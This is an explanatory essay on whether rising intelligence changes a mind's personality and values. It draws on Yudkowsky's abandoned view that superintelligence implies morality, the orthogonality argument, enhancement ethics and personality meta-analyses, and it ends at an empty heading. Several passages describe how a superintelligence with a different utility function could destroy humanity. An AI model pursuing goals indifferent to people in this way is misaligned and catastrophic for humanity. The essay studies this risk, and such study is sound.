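# Does greater intelligence inevitably change a mind's personality and values?

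## What does it mean for intelligence to reshape personality and values?

The question is whether a mind can become more intelligent while keeping the same temperament, self-image and values. Psychologists face it when they ask whether intelligent people differ in character from others, and whether a person's character changes when their intelligence rises or falls. AI researchers face it when they ask whether a system will keep the goals it was given after it becomes far more capable. Some of the disagreement is about words, because "intelligence", "personality" and "values" each cover several things, and a claim that holds for one of them may not hold for another.

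### Two meanings of intelligence

General intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems across many kinds of task. In people, psychologists usually measure it by a quantity they call g, which rests on a statistical regularity: people who do well on one kind of mental test, say vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as number series or rotating shapes in the head. In the simplest model, the standardised score of person $i$ on test $j$ is

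$x_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + s_{ij}$

Here $g_i$ is the person's level on a factor that all the tests share, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly test $j$ depends on that factor, and $s_{ij}$ is the part of the score specific to that person on that test. If the $s$ terms are uncorrelated with $g$ and with one another, two tests with $\lambda$ values of 0.8 and 0.7 will correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. An IQ score is a rough estimate of $g$, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

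g comes from comparing people, so it summarises how they differ, and a mind with nobody to compare it to has abilities but no g. The equation also shows why a higher test score doesn't always mean greater intelligence. Someone who practises number series for a month raises $s$ on that test but may leave g unchanged.

AI theorists mostly have something else in mind: instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end, whatever the end is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, an essay of 2008, points to a collection of 71 definitions of intelligence by the AI researcher Shane Legg, and remarks that many AI researchers define it by "solving problems" or "achieving goals". Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an agent with two working parts: a model that links possible actions to possible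 outcomes, and a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The standard formula has the agent pick the action $a$ with the highest value of

$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$

where $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $a$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. A more intelligent agent has better probabilities and searches through more actions. $U$ is simply an input.

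This definition treats values as separate from intelligence, so adopting it partly answers the question. By construction, an agent that fits the formula exactly can become more intelligent and still want the same things. It is a separate question whether real minds divide into two such parts. A commenter on the essay called Roko objected that his own mind did not work that way, and Yudkowsky replied that he did not regard humans as expected utility maximisers either.

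The two kinds of intelligence can differ within one person, who may do well on tests but use that ability poorly in deciding what to believe and do. Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Death Spiral*, gives his parents as an example. He took the SAT, an American college entrance test, at eleven, and says that their adult scores would have beaten his. Yet when they did something ill-advised, they told him that experience had taught them better, and when he argued against the family's religion, they told him he would understand when he was older. He calls this dysrationalia, the psychologist Keith Stanovich's word for thinking badly despite adequate intelligence. This is a son's account of a family quarrel, and his parents might tell it differently, but the pattern is familiar.

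Effectiveness is how well an agent actually achieves its goals. It differs from both kinds of intelligence because it also depends on money, health, allies and luck.

### Personality, values and self-awareness

Personality is the lasting pattern in how a mind feels, thinks and acts. Psychologists usually measure human personality with questionnaires, on five traits called the Big Five. Openness to experience covers curiosity, imagination and an interest in new ideas and art. Conscientiousness covers orderliness, self-discipline and persistence. Extraversion covers sociability, assertiveness and energy. Agreeableness covers compassion, trust and willingness to cooperate. Neuroticism is how readily a person feels anxiety, anger or sadness.

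None of the five traits describes what a person is trying to achieve. A conscientious, outgoing person may work for a hospital or for a crime syndicate. Values are what a mind cares about and uses to judge outcomes. Asking whether intelligence changes them requires distinguishing final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants as a means to something else. Someone who takes a medicine to get well, and then learns that it doesn't work, stops wanting the medicine but still wants to get well.

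Greater intelligence will change a mind's instrumental goals, because a better reasoner finds better means to its ends. The dispute over whether intelligence changes values is therefore about final goals. It is harder to settle because an observer sees only conduct. When a mind starts pursuing something new, it may have acquired a new final goal or found a new way to achieve an old one.

Self-awareness here means having an accurate model of one's own mind and situation. A system could have such a model whether or not it is conscious. Self-awareness may link intelligence to changes in personality and values, if a mind that understands its own habits and motives can revise them.

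### Change is inevitable, change is likely, values converge

People who say that intelligence reshapes a mind may be making any of three claims, and evidence against one often doesn't count against the others.

The inevitability claim is that any real rise in a mind's general intelligence changes its personality and values. One mind that became more intelligent and kept the same personality and values would disprove it. The rise would have to be in general intelligence, not just in performance on a practiced test. "Kept" also needs a threshold, because every mind that learns anything changes a little, and the claim would be trivially true if any change counted. A fair test would look for change larger than measurement error and larger than the same mind would have undergone anyway in the same time. It would also assess personality and values separately. A man who became calmer and more curious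 as his intelligence rose, but still wanted exactly what he had wanted before, would refute the claim for values while supporting it for personality.

Someone may claim only that personality and values usually change when intelligence rises. A single exception wouldn't refute this. Researchers would need to compare many minds whose intelligence had risen with a matched group whose intelligence had not, and find that both groups changed about equally. The result might well differ between children, adults and computer programs. Comparing more and less intelligent people at a single moment gives weaker evidence, because it doesn't show whether any of them changed.

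The convergence claim is that as minds become more intelligent, they come to share the same values. Evidence against it would be values that differ as much among very intelligent minds as among ordinary ones. Two brilliant people who want opposite things suggest that the claim is false, but a defender can always reply that neither is intelligent enough yet. Much of the argument about convergence is therefore theoretical, and in particular concerns whether a very intelligent mind with a strange final goal is possible at all.

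If greater intelligence inevitably changed every mind, minds would not necessarily converge on the same values, since each could change in a different direction. Convergence also does not require every mind to change, because some might already hold the shared values. And even if minds did converge, showing that their shared values were good would require a separate argument.

### How the question entered AI theory

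Yudkowsky's own history is a useful case because he held the convergence claim, defended it in public, gave it up, and later wrote about how each of these happened. *My Childhood Death Spiral* describes how, as a boy, he concluded that anyone who played down intelligence did not understand it. Looking back, he could see that his own intelligence had affected every part of his life and personality. When people told him that intelligence has nothing to do with wisdom or with being a good person, he asked about self-awareness. "Modeling yourself takes intelligence", he wrote, if only because learning evolutionary psychology, the study of how natural selection shaped human motives, requires it. He wanted everyone, himself included, to have more intelligence. In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky adds that intelligence was "a terminal value", or final goal, to him then.

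In 1996 Yudkowsky came across the idea of the Singularity, the point at which technology produces minds smarter than human ones, and decided to spend his life bringing it about. When someone then asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he reasoned from his own case. He had used his intelligence to work out his own code of ethics, while a chimpanzee could not follow the Prisoner's Dilemma, the puzzle in which two players each gain by betraying the other although both would do better if neither did. He concluded that superintelligence must bring "supermorality", an inference he now calls "the real wrong turn".

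The first commenter imagined a cow thinking the same thing as the bolt went into its brain. Yudkowsky called this a bad surface analogy, but another reader replied that it was more than superficial, because humans are far more intelligent than cows and use that intelligence for ends no cow would choose. That seems right, and it shows that a more intelligent mind need not serve a less intelligent one, though a believer in convergence could still say that humans are only partway to the right values.

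In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky reconstructs an argument that he had by 1997 and thought of as formal. Suppose that life has no meaning, so that every outcome has a utility of zero. That possibility adds the same amount to the expected utility of every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best, and one may always act as if life has a meaning. Since humans have failed to discover that meaning, he concluded that the right thing to do was to build a superintelligence and let it find out.

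The cancelling is arithmetically sound, and he later noticed that it works just as well if every outcome is worth 100. But the conclusion depends on the unstated premise that a superintelligence would do whatever it worked out it should do. He had been thinking of "should" as something that compels any mind that perceives it, so a mind that derived a "should" would have to obey.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later wrote *Superintelligence*, questioned this premise in a mailing-list exchange in December 1998. He granted that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad, but said that whether it is motivated to act accordingly "is a different question". He pointed out that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and saw no reason why this should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He proposed building strong moral drives into the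 machines. Yudkowsky (1998) called that exactly the wrong answer, arguing that an AI should look for correct answers rather than carry a particular set chosen by its makers. He also said that making sure superintelligences were kind to humans would be immoral.

In his reply, he asked whether Bostrom knew all the consequences of making an AI place a high value on human survival, and how Bostrom would define "human". He also worried that small errors in the first formulation would grow. These are real difficulties in writing values into a machine, but they don't affect Bostrom's distinction between knowing what is good and caring about it.

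Yudkowsky took years to change his mind. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he dates his first doubt to 2000, when it struck him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. He saw this as a small problem that he could fix by working out how to give an AI a fallback morality in case pure logic supplied none. An AI's benevolence had become a design problem, and the abstract of his 2001 technical report, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, describes it as "another question", separate from how to create the mind. He admits in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that he still kept the old theory alongside the contingency plan, conceding first a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%.

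He finally abandoned it when he formed a more general idea of what intelligence does. While writing a science-fiction story, he imagined a physical device that forced the future into a narrow range of outcomes without thinking. He compared it with human intelligence and natural selection, and saw that all three were optimisation processes. He also saw that a mind given a different utility function "would steer the future anywhere". He now believed that his own 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

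Yudkowsky's early argument was that intelligence shapes a mind's character and self-knowledge, that a more intelligent mind understands ethics better, and that a mind that understands what it should do will do it, so a superintelligence will be moral. The claim he later gave up outright is the third, a version of what philosophers call moral internalism. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), disputing Yudkowsky's case for AI risk, quotes his later position: "AIs are not automatically nice; moral internalism is false". Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice.

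In 1999, Yudkowsky expected any superintelligence to come up with the right answer about morality. He later objected, in *Could Anything Be Right?*, that a mind which starts with no notion of morality has no procedure for finding it and no way to recognise it when found. When such a mind works out what to do next, it may be answering a question other than what is right. He adds in a companion essay, *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, that no argument would persuade every physically possible mind. On this view, intelligence can improve a mind's ethics only if the mind already has some human-like moral starting point.

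Yudkowsky seems to have kept the step about character. His "real wrong turn" comes after it, and the postscript where he lists how his views on intelligence have changed mentions neither his personality nor self-modelling. This is weak evidence that he still holds this view, because he reports it as a lesson he drew when young, and leaving it out of the postscript is not much of an endorsement. His case is even weaker evidence about minds in general, because nobody can compare him with a less intelligent Yudkowsky who had the same parents, books and quarrel over religion.

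Other people still draw the inference he dropped. *A Critique of MIRI's "The Problem"*, a 2025 forum post, holds that an AI which keeps improving itself "necessarily leads" to what it calls Superwisdom. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the same year. Its online supplement, *Orthogonality*, imagines aliens who care about having a prime number of stones in their nests, and argues that if they got smarter they would not suddenly realise they should care about something else. This rules out one way for intelligence to change values, the discovery that the old ones were a mistake. An alien might still stop caring about primes after coming to understand why it cared, even if it found no mistake.

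## Why might raising intelligence change a mind's self-awareness and character?

The alien's change of heart would come from self-knowledge, and Yudkowsky's early remark that modelling yourself takes intelligence suggests that something similar could happen to any mind whose intelligence rises. He didn't set the argument out in steps, but it would go roughly like this:

1. General intelligence works on every subject, including the mind that has it. So a mind that becomes more intelligent gets a more accurate model of itself.
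2. A more accurate self-model exposes habits, motives and inconsistencies that the mind had not noticed.
3. A mind that notices these can act on them.
4. So its character changes.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises. In step 3, a mind can act on what it sees, and in step 4, it does. The argument would support the inevitability claim only if every step were about what must happen.

### Testing the premises

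Self-modelling may take intelligence, but more intelligence doesn't necessarily improve a mind's self-model. Reading takes eyesight, yet people who get better glasses don't necessarily read more. To improve its self-model, a mind has to apply its ability to itself, and it needs evidence to work from. People cannot watch their own brains at work, and someone may analyse other people's motives brilliantly without keeping track of their own. A mind also becomes harder to model as it gains more plans and subtler reasons, so its self-model could improve and still cover a smaller share of it. The first premise is still plausible as a tendency, because remembering past episodes, spotting patterns in them and learning psychology all draw on general ability.

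Good reasoners are also good at making excuses, which is a problem for the second premise. Yudkowsky says his parents "used their intelligence only to defeat itself". In a 2025 post, *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (ways of making people more intelligent), says he thinks people can fool themselves fairly easily about something abstract and distant, but much less easily about something concrete and near. What counts as concrete depends on what a person understands. Someone who knows how infection works recoils from a needle that has just been in a person with HIV, even though the virus is invisible.

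If he is right, someone who understands how people compete for status should more easily notice that competition in their own quarrels. But a flattering mistake about your own motives may do you no harm for years, unlike a mistake about a needle, which can kill you.

The third premise leaves out the steps of wanting to change and succeeding. In *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, the philosopher David DeGrazia (2005) imagines a man called Chris who knows he is anxious and second-guesses his decisions. Despite this insight, his wish to be more outgoing, and years of psychotherapy, Chris is still anxious, and he now hopes that an antidepressant will change him.

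Self-knowledge can also help a mind stay as it is. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader predicted that once factories could grow steak in vats, effective advertising would explain to people why killing cows was wrong. Another reader wanted only steak from a real cow and, fearing they might overestimate their resistance to advertising, committed to this in writing. This reader noticed a possible weakness and acted to protect a preference from it. A more intelligent mind could do this far better, by working out which experiences would weaken its loyalties and avoiding them.

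Suppose a mind whose intelligence has risen must do four things to lose a flaw: examine it, describe it correctly, want to be rid of it and succeed in removing it. If each step has a made-up 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the mind loses the flaw with probability $0.8^4$, or about 41%. If it has five such flaws and the chances are independent, it loses at least one with probability $1 - 0.59^5$, or about 93%. The chances wouldn't really be independent, since a mind that never examines itself would keep all five flaws, and losing one bad habit may be too small a change to count as a change of character. The argument still gives a reason to expect some change, but not to think that every mind must change.

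### An angry manager

Suppose Nora, a manager, becomes much better at reasoning. She has always believed that she shouts at colleagues who correct her because she cares about accuracy. Now she notices that the same correction doesn't bother her when it comes by private email. If her anger were about accuracy, it wouldn't matter whether other people saw the correction. She concludes that her anger is an attempt to gain status.

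She can now compare her options. Let $S$ be the effect of a response on her standing and $F$ its effect on how fairly she treats people. How much she wants each response is

$U = w_S S + w_F F$

where the weights $w_S$ and $w_F$ are how much she cares about standing and fairness.

| Response | $S$ | $F$ | $U$ if both weights are 1 | $U$ if $w_S$ is 3 and $w_F$ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shout | −1 | −2 | −3 | −5 |
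| Calmly humiliate the colleague | +3 | −2 | +1 | +7 |
| Thank the colleague | 0 | +2 | +2 | +2 |

If Nora cares equally about both, she starts thanking people. This is hard at first, but after a year she gets angry less often, and a personality questionnaire would probably score her as more agreeable and less neurotic. If standing matters three times as much to her, she stops shouting and learns to put people down with a quiet question. She may also look calmer on a questionnaire, but she still wants the same thing and now gets more of it.

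Nora gains the same intelligence and makes the same discovery in both cases, which differ in how much she already cared about fairness. She stops shouting either way, so to tell the cases apart, an observer would have to watch her when thanking a colleague would mean losing a promotion. The weights she gives to fairness and status stay fixed in both cases, so even the Nora who becomes kinder has changed in personality without changing her final goals. She might also have lost her taste for status once she saw it plainly, as some people do, but the argument from self-modelling doesn't show that she must.

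### Other routes from intelligence to character

A mind's character could also change without any self-study. Benson-Tilsen's companion post, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, lists reasons why people with amplified intelligence might favor some activities over others, and only some of those reasons depend on intelligence itself.

Greater intelligence would probably change a person's interests, because a more able person can do more things well, and people tend to enjoy what they do well. Benson-Tilsen guesses that very intelligent people are drawn to work that is individualistic, technical, ambitious and full of puzzles. Years of such work would shape anyone's habits, however intelligence and personality turn out to correlate in studies. Which habits form depends on the activities available. A gifted child may grow up differently in a town with a chess club and no theatre than in one with a theatre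 and no chess club.

How other people treat someone depends on how far that person's intelligence differs from theirs. Benson-Tilsen suspects that some clever children suffer from schools that stifle them and classmates who bully them. Such children may also notice sooner that adults don't follow their own rules, and lose faith in society. He thinks some of them, having too few peers, come to prefer ambitious projects that need nobody's permission, such as building AI. He calls this speculative and doesn't know whether such an upbringing pushes 4% or 40% of clever children into AI. If he is right, bringing these children together would prevent much of the effect without changing their intelligence. He also suggests that extremely intelligent people may become overconfident because they are the smartest people around. That cause would mostly disappear if everyone's intelligence rose together.

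The side effects of changing a brain to raise its intelligence depend on the method. Williams syndrome, which results from a missing stretch of chromosome 7, shows how one biological change can affect several traits. People who have it usually struggle with arithmetic and shapes, yet many are fluent talkers, and as children they show little fear of strangers. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon attributes this pattern to the relative size of brain regions. The back of the cortex is smaller than usual and the frontal lobes are not, so in his account frontal signals, including some social emotions, dominate. Practice might explain the fluency instead, since children exercise the abilities they have, but it would hardly explain the lack of fear. The syndrome lowers most abilities, so it is evidence about how traits are linked in the brain but isn't an example of rising intelligence.

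One general reason to expect such side effects is that evolution adapted each part of the brain to work with the other parts as they are, so strengthening one part may disrupt the rest. A person's goals could change gradually without their noticing. Bostrom has suggested, as a rule of thumb, that if a simple mutation could have produced an enhancement with no drawbacks, the enhancement would probably have evolved already. But the drawback need not involve character. Natural selection favoured people who left many children when food was scarce, so an enhancement that merely burns more energy could have been a disadvantage then, even if it would matter little today.

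Benson-Tilsen notes that knowing they have been enhanced may also change how people think of themselves and what they feel called to do. The same could happen to people whose treatment had failed, if nobody had told them so.

Researchers could separate these causes by comparing people who reached the same level of intelligence by different means, such as gene editing before birth and a brain implant in adulthood. A change that appeared in only one group would suggest that the method caused it, while a change in both would more likely be an effect of intelligence, although both groups might also have met with the same envy or admiration. Researchers would also have to account for who chooses enhancement. Benson-Tilsen suggests that the first people to use such methods, or the parents who choose them for their children, may already be unusually reckless or contemptuous of norms. Enhanced people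 could then differ in character from everyone else even if enhancement had not changed anyone's character.

### Would the enhanced person be the same person?

Philosophers who debate enhancement often ask whether someone would remain the same person after it. The bioethicist Carl Elliott worries that making a man smarter or giving him a different personality means "in some sense, transforming him into a new person". DeGrazia replies that "identity" has two meanings. Numerical identity is being the same individual over time, as a car stays the same car after a change of tyres. Narrative identity is a person's self-conception: their central values, the roles they identify with and the story they tell about their life.

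DeGrazia thinks the worry about enhancement often depends on switching between narrative and numerical identity. The argument is that enhancement alters a person's identity, that altering a person's identity is very bad, and that enhancement is therefore very bad. The first premise is true of narrative identity, but the second is obviously true only of numerical identity, where it would mean that someone had ceased to exist. An enhanced person would remember life before the treatment and would probably keep most of their intentions and attitudes. Keeping those intentions and attitudes counts against a complete change of character, though DeGrazia assumes it would happen without evidence from cases. *Enhancement and Identity*, which approaches the subject from social psychology, cautions that the distinction is clear in philosophy but fuzzy in people's ordinary thinking.

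DeGrazia also asks whether some traits belong to a core that nobody should alter. He argues that personality doesn't, since people generally applaud someone who sets out to become less cynical or less shy. He says the same of intelligence, which parents try to raise with preschool and educational games. An opponent could say that preschool and games only help a child reach a potential fixed by its genes. DeGrazia answers that genes and environment produce intelligence together, and that genes mutate during life. If a lucky mutation made him much more intelligent, the new level would become his baseline, and he sees no reason to treat a deliberate genetic change differently.

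This discussion concerns whether people may change such traits. DeGrazia largely leaves aside whether changing one also changes the others. In his examples, Chris takes a drug to change his personality and an academic called Darian has a genetic intervention for her memory, as two separate projects. He expects any successful enhancement to affect how a person sees themselves, but he says the same of getting fit or becoming better looking. A person's self-image can also change without becoming more accurate.

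Susan Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, considers the much larger changes that many transhumanists, who want technology to take people beyond human limits, hope to undergo. You add circuits to your working memory, gain abilities that are no longer recognisably human within a few decades, and after some centuries become the same kind of being as a superintelligent AI. She argues that if you lose an essential property along the way, a different person gets the benefits.

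Transhumanists usually assume what Schneider calls patternism, the view that you are the pattern of information in your brain, including your memories, values and emotional dispositions. She tests this with a case from the philosopher Thomas Reid. An old general remembers capturing a flag as a young officer, and the officer remembered being flogged as a boy. If shared memory makes two people identical, the boy is the officer and the officer is the general, so the boy must also be the general. But by the same test he isn't, because the general has forgotten the flogging. A patternist could instead say that a person survives gradual change, but would then have to say how much change is too much. Schneider doesn't know whether even giving a law student a memory chip would be too sharp a break.

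She also imagines a clinic replacing someone's neurons with artificial ones, 1% at a time. She says no single percentage could mark the point where the person ends, so something must be deeply wrong with patternism. But the lack of a sharp boundary isn't enough to show that, since no single hair marks the point where a man becomes bald, and there are still bald men. Her question about the middle cases is harder to dismiss, and it affects the inevitability claim, which is about one mind that changes. If a mind's values are part of what makes it that mind, a large enough change of values would replace it with another mind rather than change it, though people who had to live with the new mind would still care about its values.

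In *Truly Human Enhancement*, Nicholas Agar accepts moderate improvements but opposes those that greatly exceed what humans can now do. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he illustrates the danger of radical enhancement with the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take people over. The victims keep all their personal memories but have the aliens' values. They have survived if memory is the test, but hardly anyone would want to survive that way. The film doesn't show that greater intelligence would have this effect, because the aliens install the new values. A commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies explains that Agar himself links enhancement to identity through autobiographical memory, the running story people tell themselves about their lives. The danger would be greatest if an enhanced mind found its earlier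 life too trivial to belong to that story, but we can only guess whether it would, because nobody has met such a mind.

DeGrazia argues that a person's free consent settles much of the moral question. *Identification with Change*, a reply to him, questions whether people can give such consent in the most drastic cases. It draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experiences, which people cannot properly judge beforehand because the experience changes what they know and prefer. It concludes that many core traits are off limits in practice, even if not in principle. Someone consenting to a great increase in intelligence may be unable to foresee what their later mind will want.

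### The case for and against amplifying human intelligence

Benson-Tilsen asks in two posts whether amplifying human intelligence would raise or lower the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as general as a human's. He assumes that AGI would kill everyone unless someone first worked out how to align it, or make it reliably pursue good ends. By strong amplification he means a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points. His broad definition of intelligence includes wisdom, good judgement and empathy, but excludes kindness, agreeableness, emotional regulation and conscientiousness. This definition partly settles the question of character, because if empathy counts as intelligence, raising intelligence can automatically change a person's temperament. In practice, he says, intelligence means IQ, because IQ is easy to measure.

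In favour, he applies the reversal test, from a paper Bostrom co-wrote. Making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the danger, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one, so a higher level would probably help. The reply in the second post is that institutions have adapted to people as they are, and a sudden shift could damage society's ability to control dangerous technology.

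He also argues that more intelligent AI researchers would see the danger sooner and stop. Their values wouldn't have to change. Most leaders in the field don't want everyone to die, he says, so they only need to understand what they are building.

On values, the first post says that "even values depend on understanding", which in turn takes brainpower, while the second says that a shortage of ideas may not be what holds better values back. According to the second post, people need time to act on their stated values and to examine where these conflict with the values they live by, and in the end they have to decide what they care about. Both posts can be right, since understanding may be necessary for better values but not sufficient. Amplification might then produce people who are more capable but no wiser, which he compares to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's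 self-control. He presents this as one of many possible objections and says that he doesn't believe all of them.

A commenter on the second post noted that millions of people have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them work on the risks of AI, even now that the subject is well known. The commenter took this to suggest that skill at strategy has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Someone tentatively replied that amplifying intelligence would still be very valuable, but that it would also be worth learning how to influence other traits, for example through good parenting. The first comment is a fair objection to the idea that high intelligence by itself leads people to the same priorities, but it is less relevant to whether raising someone's intelligence changes them.

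Another commenter, writing under Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, objected that amplification has the same problem as AI alignment, because it isn't obvious how to increase a mind's intelligence while keeping its preferences the same. An amplified human would at least start with human preferences, which an AI might not. The lack of a known method for keeping preferences fixed also doesn't mean they will change.

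## Do more intelligent people have different personalities and values?

No known method raises an adult's IQ by 30 points, so most of the human evidence comes from comparing people who already differ in intelligence. Psychologists give people both an intelligence test and a personality questionnaire, then calculate how strongly the scores correlate. A meta-analysis averages the results of many such studies, usually giving more weight to the larger ones.

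Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, give average correlations between dozens of traits and general mental ability, their term for what g measures. The paper's tables come from their book *Of Anchors & Sails*, which describes 3,543 meta-analyses relating 79 personality traits to 97 mental abilities. *Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022) combined 272 samples totaling 162,636 people. The two projects found almost the same results for the Big Five.

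| Trait | Stanek and Ones: $r$ | People | Anglim and colleagues: $r$ | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .21 | 280,446 | .17 | 112,737 |
| Neuroticism | −.07 | 403,087 | −.08 | 116,515 |
| Extraversion | −.01 | 393,929 | −.01 | 110,673 |
| Agreeableness | −.01 | 329,621 | .00 | 109,984 |
| Conscientiousness | .01 | 345,165 | −.02 | 120,885 |

More intelligent people tend to be more open to experience and very slightly less neurotic. They are about the same as everyone else on the other three Big Five traits. The two projects behind these findings probably share many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be. But they handled the data differently. Stanek and Ones sorted many different questionnaires into their own scheme of traits, while Anglim and colleagues accepted only four widely used families of questionnaire.

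### How to read a correlation

A correlation $r$ of 1 means that two scores rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 means that a straight line through one score doesn't help to predict the other, and a negative value means that one tends to fall as the other rises. If you measure both scores in standard deviations from the average, the best straight-line prediction is

$\hat{z}_{\text{trait}} = r \times z_{\text{intelligence}}$

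The correlation between intelligence and openness is roughly 0.2. Someone with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average in intelligence, so their expected openness is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 standard deviations above average, which is higher than about 66% of people. The square of the correlation is 0.04, which means that 4% of the variation in openness is associated with differences in intelligence.

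The prediction is an average, and individuals vary widely around it. If both scores follow a bell curve, about a third of people with an IQ of 130 are less open than the average person. If two people are picked at random, the more intelligent one will also be more open about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Neuroticism's correlation with intelligence is −.07, so a person with an IQ of 130 would be expected to score at about the 44th percentile.

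If minds converge as their intelligence rises, very intelligent people should differ from one another less than people in general do. With a correlation of 0.2 between IQ and openness, the standard deviation of openness among people with the same IQ is $\sqrt{1 - 0.2^2}$, or 98% of that in the whole population. This calculation assumes that the spread is equal at every level of intelligence, so it can't rule out a smaller spread among the most intelligent people.

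Questionnaires and tests both contain random error, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. Correcting for this raises the correlation between intelligence and openness to .26 in Stanek and Ones's data and .20 in the data of Anglim and colleagues, but doesn't change the overall conclusion.

### Narrower traits

Each of the Big Five combines several narrower traits, so a near-zero correlation between intelligence and the broad trait can hide stronger correlations with the narrower ones. Stanek and Ones report correlations with intelligence of .31 for interest in ideas (part of openness), .27 for industriousness, −.24 for uneven temper and .21 for compassion. On these figures, intelligent people would be noticeably kinder, calmer and harder-working than others. Stanek and Ones also say that some traits outside openness are more strongly linked to ability than openness is.

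Three of those four figures depend heavily on one survey, which can happen when a meta-analysis weights studies by size. Project Talent, a large study of American high-school students, supplied about 99% of the people behind the figure for compassion. A second set of tables by Stanek and Ones, *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent* (2023), leaves that survey out. Without it, the figure for compassion drops from .21 to −.01, industriousness from .27 to .10, and uneven temper shrinks from −.24 to −.07, while the figure for ideas stays at .31.

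Other questionnaires also show little link between intelligence and kindness. Anglim and colleagues found that intelligence correlated at .10 and .01 with compassion on two questionnaires, and at −.07 with altruism on a third. The correlation with industriousness was −.06. Only interest in ideas had a clear correlation, at .25, which is unsurprising because people with this trait enjoy puzzles and abstract questions. One of the questionnaires also includes questions about how clever people think they are, which raise its correlation with intelligence without measuring character.

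Other narrow traits are weakly linked to intelligence in ways that fit some stereotypes. More intelligent people are slightly less gregarious (−.08) and less orderly (−.04 to −.07, depending on the questionnaire), and questions about cleaning and tidying had some of the strongest negative correlations. These small differences add up. When Anglim and colleagues predicted intelligence from all 30 narrow traits in one questionnaire, the predictions correlated .40 with the actual scores (16% of the variance), compared with .22 (5%) for the five broad traits. So intelligence goes with a recognisable profile of small differences, but that profile leaves 84% of the variance in intelligence unexplained.

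The two meta-analyses found very different correlations between intelligence and having a socially desirable personality overall. Some psychologists measure this by combining the socially desirable ends of all the traits into a single "general factor of personality". Stanek and Ones report a correlation of .30 between this factor and general mental ability, from 12,736 people, but the correlation varied greatly between studies. Anglim and colleagues report .06, from 55,169 people. The gap is so large that the result probably depends on how each study built the factor.

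Openness correlated .18 with intelligence when little depended on the results but only .06 when a lot did, typically in job applications, where people have a reason to describe themselves as more curious than they are. Among people over 60, the correlation between intelligence and neuroticism was −.24, three times the overall figure, although this comes from only about 2,500 people. Ageing might be damaging reasoning and raising anxiety in the same people, which would explain the correlation without intelligence making anyone calmer. None of these comparisons shows whether anyone's personality changed.

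### The Mensa study

An average over the whole population might miss differences that appear only among the most intelligent people. *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?* (Fries, Kovacs et al., 2022) surveyed 617 members of Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on an intelligence test, in Austria, Germany, Hungary, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. They answered the HEXACO questionnaire, which measures six traits. It adds honesty–humility, a tendency to treat others fairly even when you could get away with exploiting them, to the Big Five. It also rearranges some of the Big Five, so that emotionality covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality.

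The researchers compared the members with three reference groups: 9,491 German speakers, 100,318 people who had taken the test online and 2,868 students. The members scored as more honest and humble, less emotional, less extraverted and more conscientious than all three groups.

We can compare these gaps with what the correlations in ordinary samples predict. The average person in the top 2% is about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. If Mensa members are typical of very intelligent people, their gap on each HEXACO trait should be about 2.4 times the correlation Anglim and colleagues found between that trait and intelligence.

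| Trait | Expected gap, in standard deviations | Gap Fries and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty–humility | +0.05 | +0.28 to +0.73 |
| Emotionality | −0.17 | −0.27 to −0.73 |
| Extraversion | −0.05 | −0.25 to −0.65 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.00 | +0.23 to +0.41 |
| Openness | +0.24 | 0.00 to +0.55 |

The gap in openness is about as large as expected, but the other gaps are much larger than expected. Perhaps personality changes more steeply with intelligence near the top of the scale. Anglim and colleagues looked for this kind of curve and found little sign of it, but an ordinary sample of 200 people contains only about four from the top 2%, which is too few to learn much about that group.

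A simpler explanation is that Mensa members are unusual in ways other than intelligence. They chose to take an admission test and join a society, and these 617 volunteered for a survey that took up to an hour. Conscientious people seem more likely to finish such a survey. People who struggle to find company may be keener to join a club where they expect to fit in, which could explain why the members scored as much as 1.08 standard deviations lower in sociability. The reference groups weren't random samples either. For honesty–humility, the gap is 0.28 against one group and 0.73 against another, so changing the comparison group shifts the result by more than intelligence would be expected to shift it.

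Small studies of selected people can also find links that larger studies don't confirm. *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology* (Colom and Shih Ma, 2024) reports a correlation of −.24 between g and agreeableness among 299 first-year psychology students in Madrid. The agreeableness factor also included low hostility and low paranoia. When Colom and Shih Ma analysed ability and personality separately and then compared them, the two were unrelated.

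### Honesty, manipulation and cruelty

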